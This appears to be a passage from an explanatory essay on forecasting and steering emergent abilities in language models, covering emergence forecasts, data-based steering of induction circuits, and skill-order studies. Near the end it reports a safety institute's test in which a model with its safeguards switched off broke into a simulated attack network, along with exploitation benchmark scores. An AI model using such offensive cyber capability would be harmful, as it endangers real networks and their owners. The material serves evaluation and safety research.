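A forecast at four times the compute could be useful to a developer planning the next model. But 0.1 nats is a generous margin for large models, because a small error in loss can mean a large error in size. For a difficult programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues put the threshold about 0.15 nats below Llama 2 70B's loss. They converted this to a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta did not release a larger Llama 2.

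Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the model, such as the formation of a circuit, or bring out an ability the model already has. Comparing attention heads before and after fine-tuning might help settle this. The method also needs solved examples for every ability it forecasts.

### Changing the data to change the circuit

If researchers know which data build a circuit, they can also influence whether and when it forms. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) treat this as interpretability in reverse, starting from the internal structure they want and calculating which training data would produce it.

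Their method first measures how much each attention head's weights can vary before the loss rises. Let $\mu$ be the list of these measurements, and let $h$ describe how much weight training gives to each token. For small changes,

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

where each entry of the matrix $\chi$ is the effect of one token on one head. To find the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired change in the heads, they invert the relation:

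$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also works for non-square matrices. The matrix can be split into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data with a pattern among the heads. In a three-million-parameter model, the second-strongest pair linked repeated phrases with the induction circuit. For example, in a passage about an enzyme, the method picked out the enzyme's long name from its second appearance onwards.

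Wang and Murfet then retrained the model from scratch, multiplying the weight of these tokens in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds each. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and more strongly. Models with the ordinary weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

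HAPAX had already suppressed induction with a simple rule about repeated pairs of tokens. Patterning finds the relevant tokens from the network's responses, so it might also work where nobody can write such a rule. But it needs an already trained model, because it uses what researchers learned from one training run to steer a second. In this experiment, the researchers also knew from earlier work which pair corresponded to induction.

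A harder test was to choose between two circuits that fit the training data equally well. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. They left out of the training data strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting. Networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings, because most had learned to count.

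According to the theory behind the method, training should favour the solution with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for strings that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. They first added strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both solutions correctly reject these strings, but adding them raised the nesting solution's coefficient. All 100 retrained networks then learned to count.

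The attempt to favour nesting worked less well, and not in the way the calculation had predicted. The researchers added strings meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but the coefficients of both solutions fell, and that of the nesting solution fell further. Average accuracy on the missing strings moved in the intended direction, rising to 50%. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method based on very small ones. Anyone who used patterning to keep a dangerous ability from forming would need to understand such mismatches between prediction and result.

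Training on artificial data before natural text is a cruder way to influence a circuit. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with sequences of nested brackets and with patterns from cellular automata. One seed learned the John-and-Mary task within 5,000 steps after training on the cellular automata, but not after the brackets or with natural text alone. Copying did not appear in any of the models. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from so few runs.

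Making a circuit form earlier isn't always an advantage. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on the same amount of text with different batch sizes. With larger batches, induction heads formed after fewer updates, but the final loss was lowest at 64 texts per batch and rose beyond that.

### Abilities that nobody has named

All the successful forecasts were for abilities the researchers had identified in advance. Howe knew that induction was coming and that previous-token heads would come first. Snell and colleagues had a benchmark for each ability, and Wang and Murfet knew which pattern in their matrix represented induction. The local learning coefficient can be used without specifying an ability, but it doesn't identify one. The safety problem that motivated this research is partly about abilities that surprise developers, and an alarm for a known circuit doesn't protect against those.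 Howe accepts that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Large developers also rarely have spare training runs in which they deliberately blocked an ability, so they can't measure how often an alarm would be false.

If models acquire skills in a regular order and build complex ones from simpler ones, developers could predict an untested ability from the skills a model already has. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 91 tasks and models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were simple, such as changing "run" to "running", and others combined simple steps, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". Models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, even across model families trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and more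 complex reasoning came late.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found a similar regularity in ordinary word prediction. Their models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two architectures other than the transformer. All of them went through phases in which their predictions matched the statistics of progressively longer word sequences. A small model might therefore show roughly what a larger one will learn next.

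Liu and colleagues used models' internal workings to estimate the learning curve of a combined task without testing the models on it. They compared the task's function vector with those of other tasks and gave more weight to the most similar ones. Averaged over tasks, the estimates explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

The method is still some way from predicting an unknown ability. It estimates accuracy on a task at a given checkpoint from accuracy on the other tasks at that same checkpoint, so it fills in a missing measurement rather than predicting a later one. It builds function vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so some version of the model must already have the ability. The researchers also designed every combined task themselves. When they used only simple tasks for the estimate, the average error in OLMo-2 7B rose from about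 7 to 21 percentage points, so accuracy on the simple tasks was not enough to predict accuracy on the combined ones well. In 22 of the 76 cases they checked, a combined task emerged before at least one of its parts, contrary to the expected order.

Developers and governments currently rely on testing the finished or nearly finished model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised this range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, but GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards,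 the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

This ability had a name, and the institute had built the range to look for it, but nobody had identified a circuit for breaking into networks or its precursor. Howe's kind of forecast requires knowing an ability's parts as well as its name. The change from never to always also does not imply that a circuit formed between the two models. An attack takes many steps, so small gains on each one could produce the same jump, as they can with mathematics problems.

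Tests of the separate steps might then give the best warning, if they are hard enough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on individual network-attack challenges and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Scores this close to the maximum are a poor measure of how much better the next model is, or of how close the current one is to completing a whole attack.
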